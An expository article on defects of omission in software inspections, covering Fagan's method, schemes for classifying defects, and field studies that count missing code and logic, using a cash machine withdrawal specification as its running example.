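# Defects of omission in software and requirements inspection

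## What an omission defect is and how an inspection works

A software inspection is a formal review in which a small group of people, each with an assigned role, reads a specification, a design or a program to find its defects. Michael Fagan's 1976 paper *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* is the standard account of the method, which he developed at IBM. Inspectors look for wrong statements and also for defects of omission, which are needed statements that nobody wrote and so can't be seen on the page. Researchers have devised several ways of reading that might expose these omissions. The problem has recently also arisen in code that people have to review from coding agents, which are AI systems that take a task, edit a code repository and return a change.

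Here is a specification for withdrawing cash from a bank machine, short enough to read in full:

1. The customer inserts a card and types a PIN, and the machine checks the PIN with the bank.
2. The customer types an amount.
3. If the amount is greater than the balance of the account, the machine refuses the withdrawal.
4. Otherwise the bank subtracts the amount from the balance, and the machine then dispenses the notes.
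5. The machine prints a receipt with the new balance and returns the card.

Each rule makes sense, and a programmer could use them to build a machine that works on most days. But if the dispenser jams, the customer gets a receipt without the cash. The bank has already subtracted the money under rule 4, and no rule puts it back.

This is an omission defect, which means that the product lacks something it needs and the repair adds it. In a commission defect, something in the product is wrong, and the repair changes or removes it. If rule 3 had "less" instead of "greater", the machine would refuse the customers who could pay and serve the ones who couldn't, and changing one word would fix it. The jam takes more work because the new rule needs a decision that the five old ones don't contain. For example, if three notes out of five came out before the jam, someone has to decide whether the bank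 restores the whole amount or only the value of the other two.

Basili and Perricone (1982), in *Software Errors and Complexity*, made the same distinction in program code when they classified the errors in a satellite-planning system of about 90,000 lines. Their example of commission is the statement A = B * C where the programmer needed A = B + C, so the operator is wrong. Their example of omission is A = B where the programmer needed A = B + C. A subroutine call that lacks a required parameter also counts as an omission. The distinction is a little ambiguous, since A = B could be described as one wrong statement instead of a statement with a missing term and operator. The definition by repair settles most such cases. The fix for A = B only adds to the statement, so the error is an omission.

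Software engineers use the terms for these problems inconsistently. A failure is incorrect behaviour that someone observes, such as the balance that drops when no cash comes out, and a fault is the flaw in the product that causes it. The University of Waterloo's *CS430 Lecture 11 Slides* define failure in this way, use "error" for the amount by which an output is incorrect, and use "defect" as a generic term for all three. Other engineers use "error" for the human mistake behind the flaw (the analyst never thought about jams). Fagan calls the flaw itself an error, as do Basili and Perricone. From here on, "defect" means a flaw in a document or a program, and "error" appears only in the names and figures of people who used it in that sense. A defect need not have caused a failure yet; the withdrawal specification was defective from the day someone wrote it, although no failure occurs until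 the first jam.

### What a reader compares the text with

A reader can sometimes find a commission defect from the text alone, because two rules contradict each other or one of them is absurd. Readers can rarely find an omission this way, because judging that something is missing always requires a reference, some description of what should be there. For example, the statement A = B looks valid on its own, and a reader can tell that C is missing only by knowing that the correct formula includes it.

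The reference is often a document from an earlier stage of the work. *Reading Techniques for OO Design Inspections*, for example, defines design defects partly as problems of completeness with respect to the requirements. Where no document exists, a user's need can serve as the reference. Someone using a cash machine, for instance, wants either the notes or an unchanged balance. In code, the reference is often convention. Programmers know that a routine which changes the processor's registers should usually restore them before it exits, so they can notice a missing restore without a specification. In other cases the reference is domain knowledge, such as a cash machine technician's knowledge that dispensers jam. Glass (1981), in *Persistent Software Errors*, described omitted logic as code that is "not as complex as required by the problem to be solved", so for him the reference is the problem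 itself, whether or not anyone has written it down.

In *The Empirical Investigation of Perspective-Based Reading*, Basili, Green and colleagues planted 29 defects in a 17-page requirements document for an automated teller machine and gave it to NASA software developers. The document had a general description of the problem followed by precise specifications, some of them deliberately incorrect. After a pilot run in November 1994, the researchers decided that the general description had to be completely correct in later runs, because otherwise the readers would have no basis for their decisions. Reviewers on a real project have no guarantee that any part of what they read is correct.

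The reference a reviewer needs depends on where the omission happened. *Faults of Omission* (Marick, 2000) separates omissions in coding from omissions in design and in requirements. If the bank's analysts had written a sixth rule, which restores the balance after a jam, and the programmer forgot it, a reviewer could find the omission by checking the code against each rule in the specification. But the actual specification has only five rules. If the programmer implements all five, the code matches the specification, and comparing them won't reveal that the rule about jams is missing. To find that omission, the reviewer has to turn to the customer's need or to knowledge of the hardware.

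Fagan's definition of an error covers both cases, since it includes any condition that causes a malfunction or prevents "expected or previously specified results". A forgotten sixth rule prevents a previously specified result, while the unwritten one can only count under "expected", and Fagan doesn't specify whose expectations count. *A History of Software Inspections* (Fagan, 2002) later defines a defect as a failure to satisfy the exit criteria of the stage that produced the work, including any operational defect that a customer could report. Exit criteria are the conditions that work must meet before the next stage starts. They help with omissions if they are more than a formality, but Fagan recalls that at IBM they often weren't. A requirements specification was complete once people had signed it, and people often signed because the deadline had arrived, rarely with a clear understanding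 of the contents. A reviewer who checks a design against a specification like that will let its omissions through.

### What Fagan's teams inspected, and who took part

Fagan's 1976 paper concentrates on two inspections, one when the design is complete and one when the code first compiles cleanly. It also lists inspections of test plans, test cases and user publications. Inspectors of a test plan explicitly look for omissions, since their purpose is to find "voids" in the coverage of the product's functions, such as a missing test for a jammed dispenser in the plan for the cash machine. NASA's *Peer Review and Inspections Including Checklists*, a handbook page for the agency's own projects, calls for peer reviews or inspections of requirements, plans, code, test procedures and the design items a project has selected.

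Fagan observed in 2002 that code inspections get the most attention, although inspections of requirements and designs can bring larger benefits. He suspected that code is easier to inspect. This is probably due in part to the need for a reference to check against. Reviewers can compare code with the design and a design with the requirements, but for requirements the only reference is the people who want the product and what they have managed to explain.

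Fagan considers four people a good size for an inspection team. The moderator runs the inspection and should be a competent programmer, preferably from an unrelated project. The designer produced the design, the coder translates it into code, and the tester writes or runs the test cases. If one person did several of these jobs, colleagues from similar projects fill the remaining roles. The tester seems the most likely of the four to ask about the jam, because a tester has to imagine conditions and look up the correct result for each. But this depends on the individual, and Fagan's definition of the role doesn't require it.

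### The five operations

The inspection starts with an overview, in which the designer explains the work to the whole group. IBM's *Inspections in Application Development*, a manual of 1977 for organisations that were considering the method, lists what the designer should cover: the logic, the links to other modules, the data areas. Code inspections usually skip this step because the team already knows the design. (IBM counts the moderator's planning as a separate first step and so arrives at six.)

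Preparation comes next, and each participant does it alone. They study the documents until they understand the intent and logic, and they review the kinds of error that recent inspections found most often, along with checklists of clues. IBM also tells inspectors to check that the material matches that of the previous phase, which matters for omissions.

At the meeting a "reader", usually the coder, paraphrases the design aloud, covering every piece of logic and every branch at least once. IBM wanted someone other than the author to do the reading, so that the author's interpretation could not inadvertently hide an error. When a question exposes an error, the moderator records it with its type and severity. The team then moves on without looking for a solution, because Fagan held that a team works best with one objective at a time. All higher-level documentation has to be in the room. This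 may be the most useful rule in the procedure for finding omissions, because the paraphrase covers only the branches that exist in the design. The reader of the withdrawal design would go through the refusal and the payout and then stop.

In rework, the author resolves every item on the moderator's list, and in follow-up the moderator checks that this has been done. If rework has changed more than 5 per cent of the material, the whole team inspects all of it again; below that, the moderator decides how much to check. Fagan justified this strictness by estimating that fixing an error later in the process takes 10 to 100 times as much work as fixing it at this point, counting only programmers' time.

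He advised sessions of no more than two hours, because most teams find fewer errors after that and recover only after doing different work for a while. He accepted two sessions a day. At his rate of 150 lines an hour for systems code, a two-hour session covers about 300 lines. The whole process took a team of four about 90 to 100 person-hours in systems programming. NASA's handbook page still plans meetings around the two-hour limit.

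The value of the meeting is less certain than Fagan suggested. In his experience, people found far more errors in the meeting than in preparation. Basili and colleagues cite three later studies in which meetings had little effect on the share of defects a team found, because the losses outweighed the gains. They left real meetings out of their own experiment partly for that reason.

### Error detection efficiency

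To measure how well an inspection had worked, Fagan defined

$$\text{error detection efficiency} = \frac{\text{errors found by an inspection}}{\text{total errors in the product before inspection}} \times 100$$

The percentage of errors an inspection catches can't be calculated on the day, because the total number of errors is not yet known. Fagan calculated the total later by adding the errors found in testing and use to those found in the inspection. For a COBOL program at the insurer Aetna, the result was 82 per cent, calculated after six months of use without a further error. He also used the usual percentage to estimate how many errors an inspection had missed. If inspections usually catch 50 per cent of errors and one inspection finds ten, about ten remain.

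Omissions make both uses less reliable. The total includes only errors that someone eventually noticed. If the Aetna program lacked a rule for a situation that never arose in those six months, the missing rule is in neither the numerator nor the denominator, and the 82 per cent is too high by an unknown amount. The backward calculation also assumes a fairly constant efficiency, as Fagan acknowledged. A team that is good at spotting wrong operators but poor at spotting missing rules could have a steady overall efficiency even if most of the errors it leaves behind are missing rules.

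### Walk-throughs and pull requests

From the start, inspections competed with a less formal method, the structured walk-through, in which the developer picks the reviewers, schedules the session and usually conducts it. According to IBM, errors that reviewers have already discussed privately with the developer tend not to come up at the meeting, and the next phase can generally begin without formal approval. IBM compared two similar components, and in equivalent testing the inspected one had 38 per cent fewer errors per thousand lines than the one reviewed in walk-throughs. This was a single comparison inside the company promoting inspections, so the finding that the inspected component had fewer errors is more believable than the exact figure.

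A pull request is closer to a walk-through than to an inspection. In a pull request, an author submits a proposed code change, with a description, for review before anyone merges it into the main code. The reviewer reads a diff, which shows the lines added and removed, and typically writes comments when convenient, without meeting anyone. A project may require approval before the merge, which can make a pull request stricter than a walk-through in that respect. But a pull request has no moderator from another team, no reader who paraphrases the logic, and no set preparation time, and nobody has to bring the higher-level documents. Projects can add such rules, and some reviewers follow them out of habit.

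The material also differs, because Fagan's teams inspected a design or module that its author claimed was complete, whereas a pull request contains only what changed. For the cash machine, the diff would show the line that subtracts the amount and the line that starts the dispenser. The five rules would be in another file, which the reviewer might not open, and that file would also lack the rule about the jam.

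## How omissions are classified and counted

When an inspector notices that the withdrawal rules don't cover a jammed dispenser, the categories on the inspection form determine whether the defect can later be counted as an omission. Fagan's forms listed error types, such as logic, and the inspector also marked each error as missing, wrong or extra. This defect would be recorded as missing logic.

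Gerhart (1976), in *Development of a Methodology for Classifying Software Errors*, described the structure of such schemes mathematically. In her terms, a classification scheme is a set of properties, each either true or false of any given error, and the errors that share a property form a class. A scheme is exclusive if no error belongs to two classes, inclusive if every error belongs to at least one, and full if no class is empty. Combining two schemes C and D gives their product,

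$$C \times D = \{\, c \wedge d \;:\; c \in C,\ d \in D \,\}$$

where an error belongs to the class c ∧ d if it has both properties. Gerhart proved that the product is exclusive and inclusive whenever C and D both are. Fagan's form is a product of the error types and the three marks, so it gives every error a single place only if nobody can reasonably mark the same error both missing and wrong. Gerhart accepted that some useful schemes overlap. She cared more that people should be able to decide whether a scheme overlaps, and for "missing" and "wrong" this turns out to be difficult.

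### Places for absence in the main schemes

Basili and Perricone used two categories, "omission" and "commission", so a superfluous statement counts as commission. Orthogonal Defect Classification (ODC), which Ram Chillarege and colleagues at IBM published in 1992, assigns each defect a type based on the change that corrects it, such as "checking" for a faulty condition. It then adds the qualifier "missing" or "incorrect". IEEE 1044, an engineering standard for classifying software anomalies, has an attribute called "mode" with the values "missing", "wrong" and "extra". "Wrong" also covers inconsistent or ambiguous statements.

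Researchers who run experiments on requirements reading divide omissions more finely, into missing functionality, performance, environment and interface. The missing rule about jams in the cash machine specification is missing functionality. Omitting a limit on how long the customer waits for the bank's answer would be missing performance, omitting a description of the dispenser hardware would be missing environment, and omitting the format of the messages to the bank would be missing interface. The other classes are for information that is present but ambiguous, inconsistent or incorrect.

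These classes overlap too. Rule 3 prohibits withdrawals greater than the balance, but some accounts have an overdraft. One inspector might call "balance" ambiguous because it could include the overdraft, and another might report a missing rule about overdrafts. Adding one sentence would resolve both reports, so the defect is an omission under the definition by repair, but an experimenter who had listed it as an ambiguity would count it as one.

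Some schemes have a class for omissions in documents but not for omissions in code. Shull, Feldman and colleagues (2007), in *Full Life-Cycle Defect Management Assessment*, drew up common defect types for NASA after collecting records of 1,334 inspections and 6,110 defects. They started from ODC and added categories that the agency's centres already used. Their scheme for requirements and test plans has a completeness class, which includes missing requirements and test cases. Their scheme for designs and code has ten classes, such as algorithm, logic and checking, none of which separates absent from incorrect. A missing check for an error condition and a badly written one are both classed as checking defects.

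Shull and colleagues also had to translate old records into the new types. They took the requirements defects that one centre had filed under reliability, data usage and interface and moved them all into completeness, assuming that such problems usually come from something missing. This is plausible, since undefined data items are a common complaint about requirements. But the resulting count includes defects that no inspector had recorded as omissions, and a more cautious translation of the same records would give a lower count.

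### Duraes and Madeira's field study

João Duraes and Henrique Madeira published a large count of missing code in 2006. They did it for fault injection, in which engineers plant faults in a working system to see how well it copes. They needed to know which faults programmers actually leave behind, in enough detail for a tool to imitate them. *Field Studies on Resilience*, by Duraes, Fonseca and colleagues, later described the work.

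They collected patches, which are diffs that correct a program after its release, from 12 open-source programs. They read the patches and identified 668 faults, all of which had escaped testing. The text editor Vim had 249 of them and two versions of the Linux kernel together had 93, while three programs had only two or three each. The researchers assumed that every program's requirements and specification were correct. If a patch to a cash machine's software added code to handle the jam, they would therefore count the fault as missing code, even if it originated in a rule that no analyst had written.

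The researchers classified each fault in three steps, beginning with its ODC type, which was usually obvious from the correction. The exception was "function", the type for faults that affect a sizeable capability. Correcting these requires a design change, and open-source projects seldom recorded design decisions, so the researchers had to infer them from the code. They left out ODC's timing faults because the patches contained no information about timing.

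Next they decided whether a programming construct was missing, wrong or extraneous. A construct is any building block of the language, such as a statement, expression or function call. Finally they gave the fault a specific type that named the construct and its surroundings, for example "missing function call".

| ODC type | Missing | Wrong | Extraneous | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm (steps of a procedure) | 222 | 40 | 6 | 268 |
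| Checking (conditions and validation) | 113 | 53 | 1 | 167 |
| Assignment (values given to variables) | 62 | 70 | 11 | 143 |
| Interface (calls between parts) | 11 | 38 | 0 | 49 |
| Function (sizeable capability) | 21 | 20 | 0 | 41 |
| All | 429 (64.2%) | 221 (33.1%) | 18 (2.7%) | 668 |

Missing constructs make up 83 per cent of the algorithm faults but only 22 per cent of the interface faults. One likely reason is that a compiler often rejects a call with a missing parameter, so that omission rarely reaches a release, whereas a call with a wrong value compiles. Duraes and colleagues expected extraneous code to be rare because programmers are more likely to forget something or get it wrong than to add something unnecessary. It may also be rare among patches because it often does no harm, so nobody removes it.

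Among the six programs with at least 50 faults, the share of missing constructs ranged from 44 per cent in the editor Joe to 82 per cent in ScummVM, an interpreter for adventure games. The overall figure of 64.2 per cent therefore depends partly on which programs supplied the most patches.

A missing "if" together with the statements it controls (80 faults) and a missing function call (71) were especially common. The chapter's ranking of the most common types gives the missing "if" as 9.96 per cent of faults, but 80 out of 668 is 12 per cent, so the shares of individual types are less certain than the totals in the table. The researchers also compared their results with an earlier field study of database and operating system code and found a similar spread across the ODC types. This comparison supports the proportions of algorithm or checking faults, but it didn't cover the split between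 missing and wrong.

A better comparison is *An Investigation of Java Faults Operators Derived from a Field Data Study*, in which Basso, Moraes and colleagues applied the same scheme to 574 faults in six open-source Java programs. They compared successive releases with a diff tool and used the change logs to identify the corrections. They list only the most frequent types, which cover 450 of the faults. Of these, 280 (62 per cent) are missing constructs, 158 are wrong and 12 are extraneous. That share of missing constructs is very close to the C results, but the rarer types could raise or lower it.

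### One fault under several schemes

One of the Vim patches that Duraes and colleagues print shows how much the classification of a fault depends on the level of detail. Vim reads a function name and reports "Function name required" if it finds none. The faulty program checked for this with `p == name`. The patch changed the condition to `p == name && !eap->skip`, so Vim no longer reports the error when the `skip` flag is set.

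| Scheme | Class of the Vim fault |
|---|---|
| Duraes and colleagues | Checking; missing construct (an "and" clause in a branch condition) |
| Basili and Perricone | Omission, like A = B where the programmer needed A = B + C |
| Fagan | Missing, if the inspector reports the clause; wrong, if the inspector reports the condition |
| ODC | Checking; missing or incorrect, for the same reason |
| IEEE 1044 | Mode missing for the clause, wrong for the condition |
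| Requirements scheme | Missing functionality, if the specification lacks the exception for "skip"; incorrect information, if an inspector objects to the rule as written |
| Shull and colleagues | Logic or checking, with no record of absence |

The count of omissions changes with the size of the unit the classifier uses. Suppose an "if" condition lacks a clause, and the program shows a superfluous error message as a result. At the level of the expression, a clause is missing. At the level of the statement, nothing is missing, but the "if" has the wrong condition. To a user, the defect is extra behaviour. All three descriptions are accurate. Duraes and Madeira used small units because a fault-injection tool must be told exactly which piece of code to remove.

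The programmer could also have left the old condition alone and wrapped the whole block in a new `if (!eap->skip)`, and Vim would behave the same way. Duraes and Madeira would then record a missing "if" around existing statements, and even a reader who counts only whole statements as missing would agree that one was missing. A classification based on the repair therefore partly reflects the style of the person who made it. Classifying by effect instead would group a missing "break" with a "return" that should have been a "throw", because both send the program to the wrong next statement, but it would no longer count omissions separately.

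The boundary between missing and wrong constructs noticeably affects the totals. In the chapter's ranking, missing "and" clauses in branch conditions account for nearly 8 per cent of all faults. Counting them as wrong conditions would lower the share of missing constructs from 64 to about 56 per cent and raise the share of wrong ones from 33 to about 41. The missing "and" clause doesn't appear on the Java list, which goes down to types with 11 faults, but "wrong logical expression used as branch condition" does, with 15. Java programmers may forget fewer clauses, or the Java researchers may have drawn the line between missing and wrong in a different place.

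If two people classified the same patches independently, their rate of agreement would help to settle this. Duraes and colleagues describe a manual inspection but give no such rate. Their fault types are specific enough that two trained people might well agree on most of them, but this is a guess, and it is least reliable for conditions like the one in Vim.

### Added lines as a shortcut

A fix that only adds lines presumably supplies something the program lacked, and a script can find such fixes in seconds, while reading hundreds of patches by hand is slow. In Defects4J, a collection of real bugs in Java programs with their fixes, almost 30 per cent of 395 patches only add lines. That is less than half the share of missing constructs that Duraes and Madeira found by hand. The programs and languages differ, so the gap doesn't measure the script's error, but individual patches show that the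 script misses some omissions and counts some defects that aren't omissions.

A script that looks for added lines misses omissions inside a line. The Vim diff shows one old line replaced by one new line, although the new condition keeps everything in the old one. Duraes and colleagues give another example from web security, where a patch replaces the variable `$id` with `intval($id)`, a call that converts the user's input to a number. They attribute the vulnerability to the absence of the call, but the script would miss this omission because the patch changes an existing line.

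The shortcut also counts some defects that aren't omissions. Suppose the cash machine's program sets a fee to 3 when it should be 2, and a programmer leaves that line alone and adds another below it that sets the fee to 2. The diff contains only added lines, but the defect was a wrong value. In C, a programmer can disable a superfluous block by putting `#if 0` above it and `#endif` below. This fix also only adds lines, so the shortcut would count the defect as an omission, although it was extra code.

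Comparing the old and new code word by word instead of line by line would correct the results for Vim and `intval`, because in both cases the new code keeps all of the old text and adds to it. It wouldn't help with the fee or the disabled block, where someone has to understand what the added lines do.

Tools that sort patches into repair patterns get somewhat closer to counting omissions. *Towards an automated approach for bug fix pattern detection* (2018) presents a scheme of 25 patterns in nine groups and tests it against Defects4J. One group is for conditional blocks and another is for corrections to logical or arithmetic expressions. The Vim patch would go in the expressions group, along with fixes for conditions that were wrong, while the version with a new "if" around the block would go in the conditional blocks group. That group includes removed blocks as well as added ones, so its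 size isn't a count of omissions either.

### The unit of counting and the missing column

The number of faults in a study depends on what is counted as one fault. In a second study, of 655 security patches to six web applications, Duraes and colleagues counted each code change separately. If a variable needed two cleaning functions and had neither, they recorded two fixes. They also recorded two if a single change closed two routes of attack. They left out a small share of cases, 5.4 per cent, because the patches were too complex to classify. Some of these patches created new functions or restructured the code, and a fix that needs an entirely new function probably corrects a large omission.

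Basso and colleagues didn't count a newly declared class or variable as a fault, because a declaration alone corrects nothing. Instead, they looked for corrections in the code that used it. Without this rule, they could have counted a single omission several times.

Summaries can also hide the distinction after someone has made it. *The most frequent programming mistakes* (2019), a study of security vulnerabilities, groups most mistakes into a few patterns, including "missing or extraneous function call". Because this category combines forgotten calls with superfluous ones, readers can't tell how many were omissions. Glass avoided the problem by making up his own categories, including omitted logic, but that makes it hard for other researchers to compare their numbers with his.

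*An Analysis of Defect Densities Found During Software Inspections*, by Kelly, Sherif and Hops, covers 203 inspections held between 1987 and 1990 at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which runs uncrewed planetary missions for NASA. Moderators classified every defect by severity, by checklist category and as missing, wrong or extra. The laboratory entered the severity and category in its database but left the third classification on the paper forms because it was less critical to the institution, although the analysts found it a useful guide during rework. The inspections found an average of about 17 defects each, so the database lacked this classification for roughly 3,500 defects.

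The checklist categories don't show how many defects were omissions. Completeness was among the most common categories, along with clarity, logic, consistency and functionality, but a functionality defect may be a wrong function or a missing one. The count also excludes defects inherited from earlier documents. When an inspection found a flaw in a higher-level document, the moderator recorded it as an open issue and sent it to the change control board, and Kelly and colleagues didn't track it further. For example, if a design inspection for a cash machine had revealed that the requirements lacked a rule about jams, the laboratory's defect figures would not have included the missing rule.

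## How common omission defects are and how long they last

People who write about omission defects tend to say that these defects are common, stay in a product longer than other defects, and cost more. Showing that omissions are common only requires sorting the defects from one stage of a project. Showing that they last longer requires comparing defects caught early with defects caught late, and showing that they cost more requires recording the repair time or damage for each kind. The best-known counts are relevant mainly to the first claim.

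### Missing, wrong and extra errors at inspection

IBM's manual contains a sample error analysis for code inspections, of the kind inspectors studied to prepare. IBM doesn't identify the programs. It classed 123 of the 348 errors (35 per cent) as missing, 185 (53 per cent) as wrong and 40 (11 per cent) as extra.

The share of errors that were omissions varied a lot by type. It was 3 out of 25 for the use of data areas, but 25 out of 52 for prologues, the descriptions that programmers write at the head of a module. Missing descriptions can't make a program fail, and they have little effect on the overall share. Excluding errors in prologues and comments, 93 of 273 errors were omissions, or 34 per cent.

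In August 1978 IBM added a report on PRS, an application of about 6,250 statements that one of its own teams developed in seven months. The team recorded errors at three successive inspections of the same product:

| Inspection of PRS | Missing | Wrong | Extra | Total | Missing share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial design | 5 | 13 | 0 | 18 | 28% |
| Detailed design | 110 | 64 | 16 | 190 | 58% |
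| Code | 79 | 149 | 13 | 241 | 33% |

IBM attributes the difference between detailed design and code to designs being read by people and code by compilers. A person can guess what a loose English sentence means, so a designer can easily leave out a detail or a whole function. A compiler can't guess, and its rigid rules make it easy to express an intention wrongly.

This is plausible, but IBM's instructions to inspectors suggest another explanation. IBM told them to concentrate on omissions when inspecting a detailed design and on wrong code when inspecting code. If the PRS team followed the manual, each inspection may have found mostly what the inspectors were looking for. The design inspection had also removed 110 omissions before anyone coded the design, which probably left fewer for the code inspection to find. The initial design doesn't fit IBM's explanation, since people read that too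 and most of its errors were wrong statements, but 18 errors are too few to support a conclusion.

Fagan's figures for the COBOL program at Aetna are harder to interpret. The design and code inspections together found 38 errors per thousand statements, or about 170 errors in a program of 4,439 statements. In a note to his table, Fagan says that about half of these were logic errors, and that most of the logic errors were missing logic rather than incorrect design. Missing logic therefore made up between about a quarter and a half of all errors. The total share of omissions could be higher than a half, because Fagan doesn't say how many of the other errors were missing items. He also combines the two inspections, so his figures can't show whether design and code differed as they did in PRS.

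### Glass's persistent errors

Glass studied persistent errors, his term for errors that escape early detection and surface only when the software is in use, in two operational systems for military aircraft. Project A had 150 programmers at its peak and about 500,000 instructions, and project B had 30 programmers and about 100,000 instructions. Both projects filed a handwritten report for every problem, with the user's description of the symptom, an analysis of the software fault, and the correction. Glass read the reports on the 100 most recent software errors from each project.

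The largest category was omitted logic, which he defined as code that is lacking and should be present. It had 60 of the 200 errors. He allowed an error to count in more than one category, and these are the categories that bear on omissions:

| Category | Project A | Project B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omitted logic | 36 | 24 | 60 |
| Failure to reset data | 17 | 6 | 23 |
| "If" statement too simple | 9 | 2 | 11 |
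| Requirements inadequate | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| Failure to initialise data | 4 | 1 | 5 |

The rows can't simply be added. Glass notes that a failure to reset data is almost always a case of omitted logic, and that the same is true of "if" statements that are too simple and of failures to initialise data. If he always entered such errors under omitted logic as well, the number of omissions in the code is 60. If he never did, it is 99. The truth is presumably somewhere between, because at least one error, an "if" statement with too few conditions, belonged in both categories. (The programmer who analysed that one gave the cause as "insufficient brain power applied during design".)

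Omitted logic is by far the largest category of persistent errors in Glass's study, at 30 per cent. Glass concluded that it dominates these errors, but even the upper limit of 99 errors is just under half the total.

Omitted logic was more common in the larger system, which agrees with Glass's view that programmers forget conditions when a problem has more interrelationships than they can keep in mind. But the two projects also reported different kinds of errors. Project B's reports included 11 errors in temporary patches to the machine code and 11 in comments. Project A's included neither kind, presumably because A prohibited patches and didn't file reports about comments. If those 22 errors are all separate, omitted logic makes up 24 of B's other 78, or 31 per cent, which is fairly close to A's 36 per cent.

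The sample also contains errors that hadn't persisted. Glass counted an error as persistent if it was among the latest found in a system in production. That usually works, but it also let in 17 regression errors, which programmers introduce while correcting something else. He kept them because they cost just as much, which is reasonable in a study of expensive errors, but it makes the sample less useful for studying how long errors last.

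The bigger problem is that Glass had no comparison group, because he didn't classify the errors that the same two projects had caught in reviews and early tests. If 30 per cent of those were also omitted logic, then omissions were common from the start and no more likely to persist than other errors.

### Requirements faults that turned up in testing

Omissions from requirements might be expected to last longest, since everything built later inherits them. In *Software Faults in Evolving a Large, Real-Time System*, Perry and Stieg (1992) traced faults to the phase where they originated. They studied one release of a distributed AT&T system with more than a million lines of C. About 15 to 20 per cent of the code in each release was new. The person responsible for each problem report when it was closed filled in a questionnaire about how the fault originated and what kind of testing exposed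 it.

Requirements faults made up 4.9 per cent of all reports, design faults 10.6 per cent and coding faults 18.2 per cent. About one in seven of the faults from these three development phases therefore came from the requirements. Most of the other reports concerned the tests themselves, repeated an earlier report or turned out not to be problems.

Testers found most of the requirements faults late in the testing cycle, but they found most of the other faults late too, when the testing effort was greatest, so the late discovery is weak evidence that requirements faults persist. The timing differed slightly between kinds of fault. Requirements, design and coding faults all peaked in the fourth of six equal time intervals, and in the fifth the coding faults declined while the requirements and design faults stayed at their peak. Perry and Stieg attributed the continued discovery of requirements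 and design faults to documents that lacked precision and completeness. Incompleteness is a matter of omission, but imprecision may not be, and their general survey doesn't separate the two.

A further 4 per cent of the reports concerned problems left over from previous releases. Perry and Stieg suggest that some of these may have been impossible to find until people began to use the system differently. A missing rule can easily go unnoticed in this way. For example, nobody would notice that the cash machine has no rule about jams until the bank installed a dispenser that jams.

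Respondents returned about 68 per cent of the questionnaires. They answered from memory, between one and nine months after the repairs, and management didn't allow the researchers to check the answers. The project began tracking faults only when testing started, so the data leave out the requirements faults that reviewers had caught earlier.

Counts by phase of origin probably underestimate omissions from requirements, because a fault repaired in the code looks like a coding or design fault. Someone has to check the requirements and notice that they never mentioned jams before the cash machine's problem with jams can be called a requirements fault. In Glass's sample, only 11 errors were classified as inadequate requirements, and 10 of them came from the same project. This may reflect how each project's staff filled in the forms as much as how well its analysts wrote the requirements.

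### What would show that omissions last longer

Suppose that omissions make up a share p of the defects in a product before an inspection. The inspection finds a fraction e_o of the omissions and a fraction e_c of the commission defects. The share of omissions among the defects it finds, F, and among those that remain, R, are then

$$F = \frac{p\,e_o}{p\,e_o + (1-p)\,e_c} \qquad R = \frac{p\,(1-e_o)}{p\,(1-e_o) + (1-p)(1-e_c)}$$

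If an inspection is equally good at finding omissions and other defects, omissions make up the same share of the defects found (F) and the defects remaining (R) as they do of all defects (p). R is larger than F only if the inspection is worse at finding omissions. So the claim that omissions last longer means that R is larger than F in the same product.

Suppose a program has 40 omissions and 60 commission defects, and inspectors find half of the omissions and four fifths of the commission defects. They record 20 omissions and 48 commission defects, so omissions make up 29 per cent of what they find. The program still has 20 omissions and 12 commission defects, so omissions make up 63 per cent of what remains. The inspectors would have no reason to think that omissions were their main problem, but people repairing the program a year later would find mostly omissions.

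Glass gives R (30 per cent) but no matching F, and IBM's figures for code inspections give only F. The data from the PRS project are almost enough to calculate both. Its team found another 41 errors in unit testing and 11 in system testing, and nobody found any in the pilot installation or the first six months of operation. IBM reports the 52 errors from testing only as totals. If the team had marked them as missing, wrong or extra, as it did at the inspections, readers could compare F and R for PRS.

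It also helps to know when each defect entered the product, because a recent defect has had little time to escape detection. In *An Analysis of Errors in a Reuse-Oriented Development Environment*, Thomas, Delis and Basili (1997) examined the phases in which errors arose and were detected in seven Ada simulators from NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, to compare newly written components with reused ones. They expected that a programmer who extensively modifies an old component might remove too much of it, creating an omission in code that was once complete. Comparing missing code with wrong code in the same way would test directly whether omissions last longer.

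### What omissions cost

IBM states in the PRS report that missing function is "traditionally the most difficult to fix after coding is complete". This is the opinion of experienced people, and the report contains no measurement of it. IBM does estimate that a major error takes an average of one hour to correct after an inspection, three in unit testing, seven in system testing and 20 in field testing, but these averages are for errors of every kind.

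Omissions could take longer to repair on average simply because people find them later. Suppose that in the invented program above, each defect the inspectors find takes one hour to repair, and each defect they miss surfaces in the field and takes 20. The average is then 10.5 hours for an omission and 4.8 hours for a commission defect, although both kinds take the same time to repair at any given stage. Showing that omissions inherently take longer to repair would require comparing repairs made at the same stage.

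The missing rule about jams would take more work to fix than the wrong word in rule 3, but many omissions are as small as the clause that Vim's programmers added to a condition. The average work needed to fix an omission therefore depends on how many are large and how many are small, and the published counts of missing constructs or missing logic don't separate them.

In the PRS data, missing items were more often major than wrong ones at both the detailed design and code inspections. IBM called an error major if it would cause a malfunction or prevent expected results. In the detailed design, 28 of the 110 missing items were major (25 per cent), compared with 11 of the 64 wrong ones (17 per cent). In the code, 40 of 79 missing items were major (51 per cent), compared with 50 of 149 wrong ones (34 per cent). The data come from one small project, and the moderator judged severity. Severity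 here refers to the effect of leaving an error in place, not the work of repairing it.

Glass considered that kind of harm the most important. He divided the cost of a persistent error into detection, correction and the consequences of an inoperable or unsafe product, and he thought that in aircraft software the consequences were far greater than the other two. But he assumed that late errors are expensive and didn't estimate the cost of any of the 200.

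### Definition and stage

The post-release counts come from Duraes and colleagues and from Basso and colleagues, who both classified each correction by the programming construct that was missing or wrong.

| Source | Product | When people found the defects | What counts as an omission | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, sample report | Unidentified programs | Code inspection | Any error marked missing, including comments | 35% of 348 |
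| IBM, PRS | Application, 6,250 statements | Detailed design inspection | Any error marked missing | 58% of 190 |
| IBM, PRS | The same application | Code inspection | Any error marked missing | 33% of 241 |
| Fagan | COBOL program, 4,439 statements | Design and code inspections | Missing logic only | Over a quarter of about 170 |
| Glass | Two military aircraft systems | In use | Omitted logic, with overlapping categories | 30% to 50% of 200 |
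| Duraes and colleagues | 12 open-source programs | After release | A missing construct, however small | 64% of 668 |
| Basso and colleagues | Six open-source Java programs | After release | A missing construct, however small | 62% of 450 |

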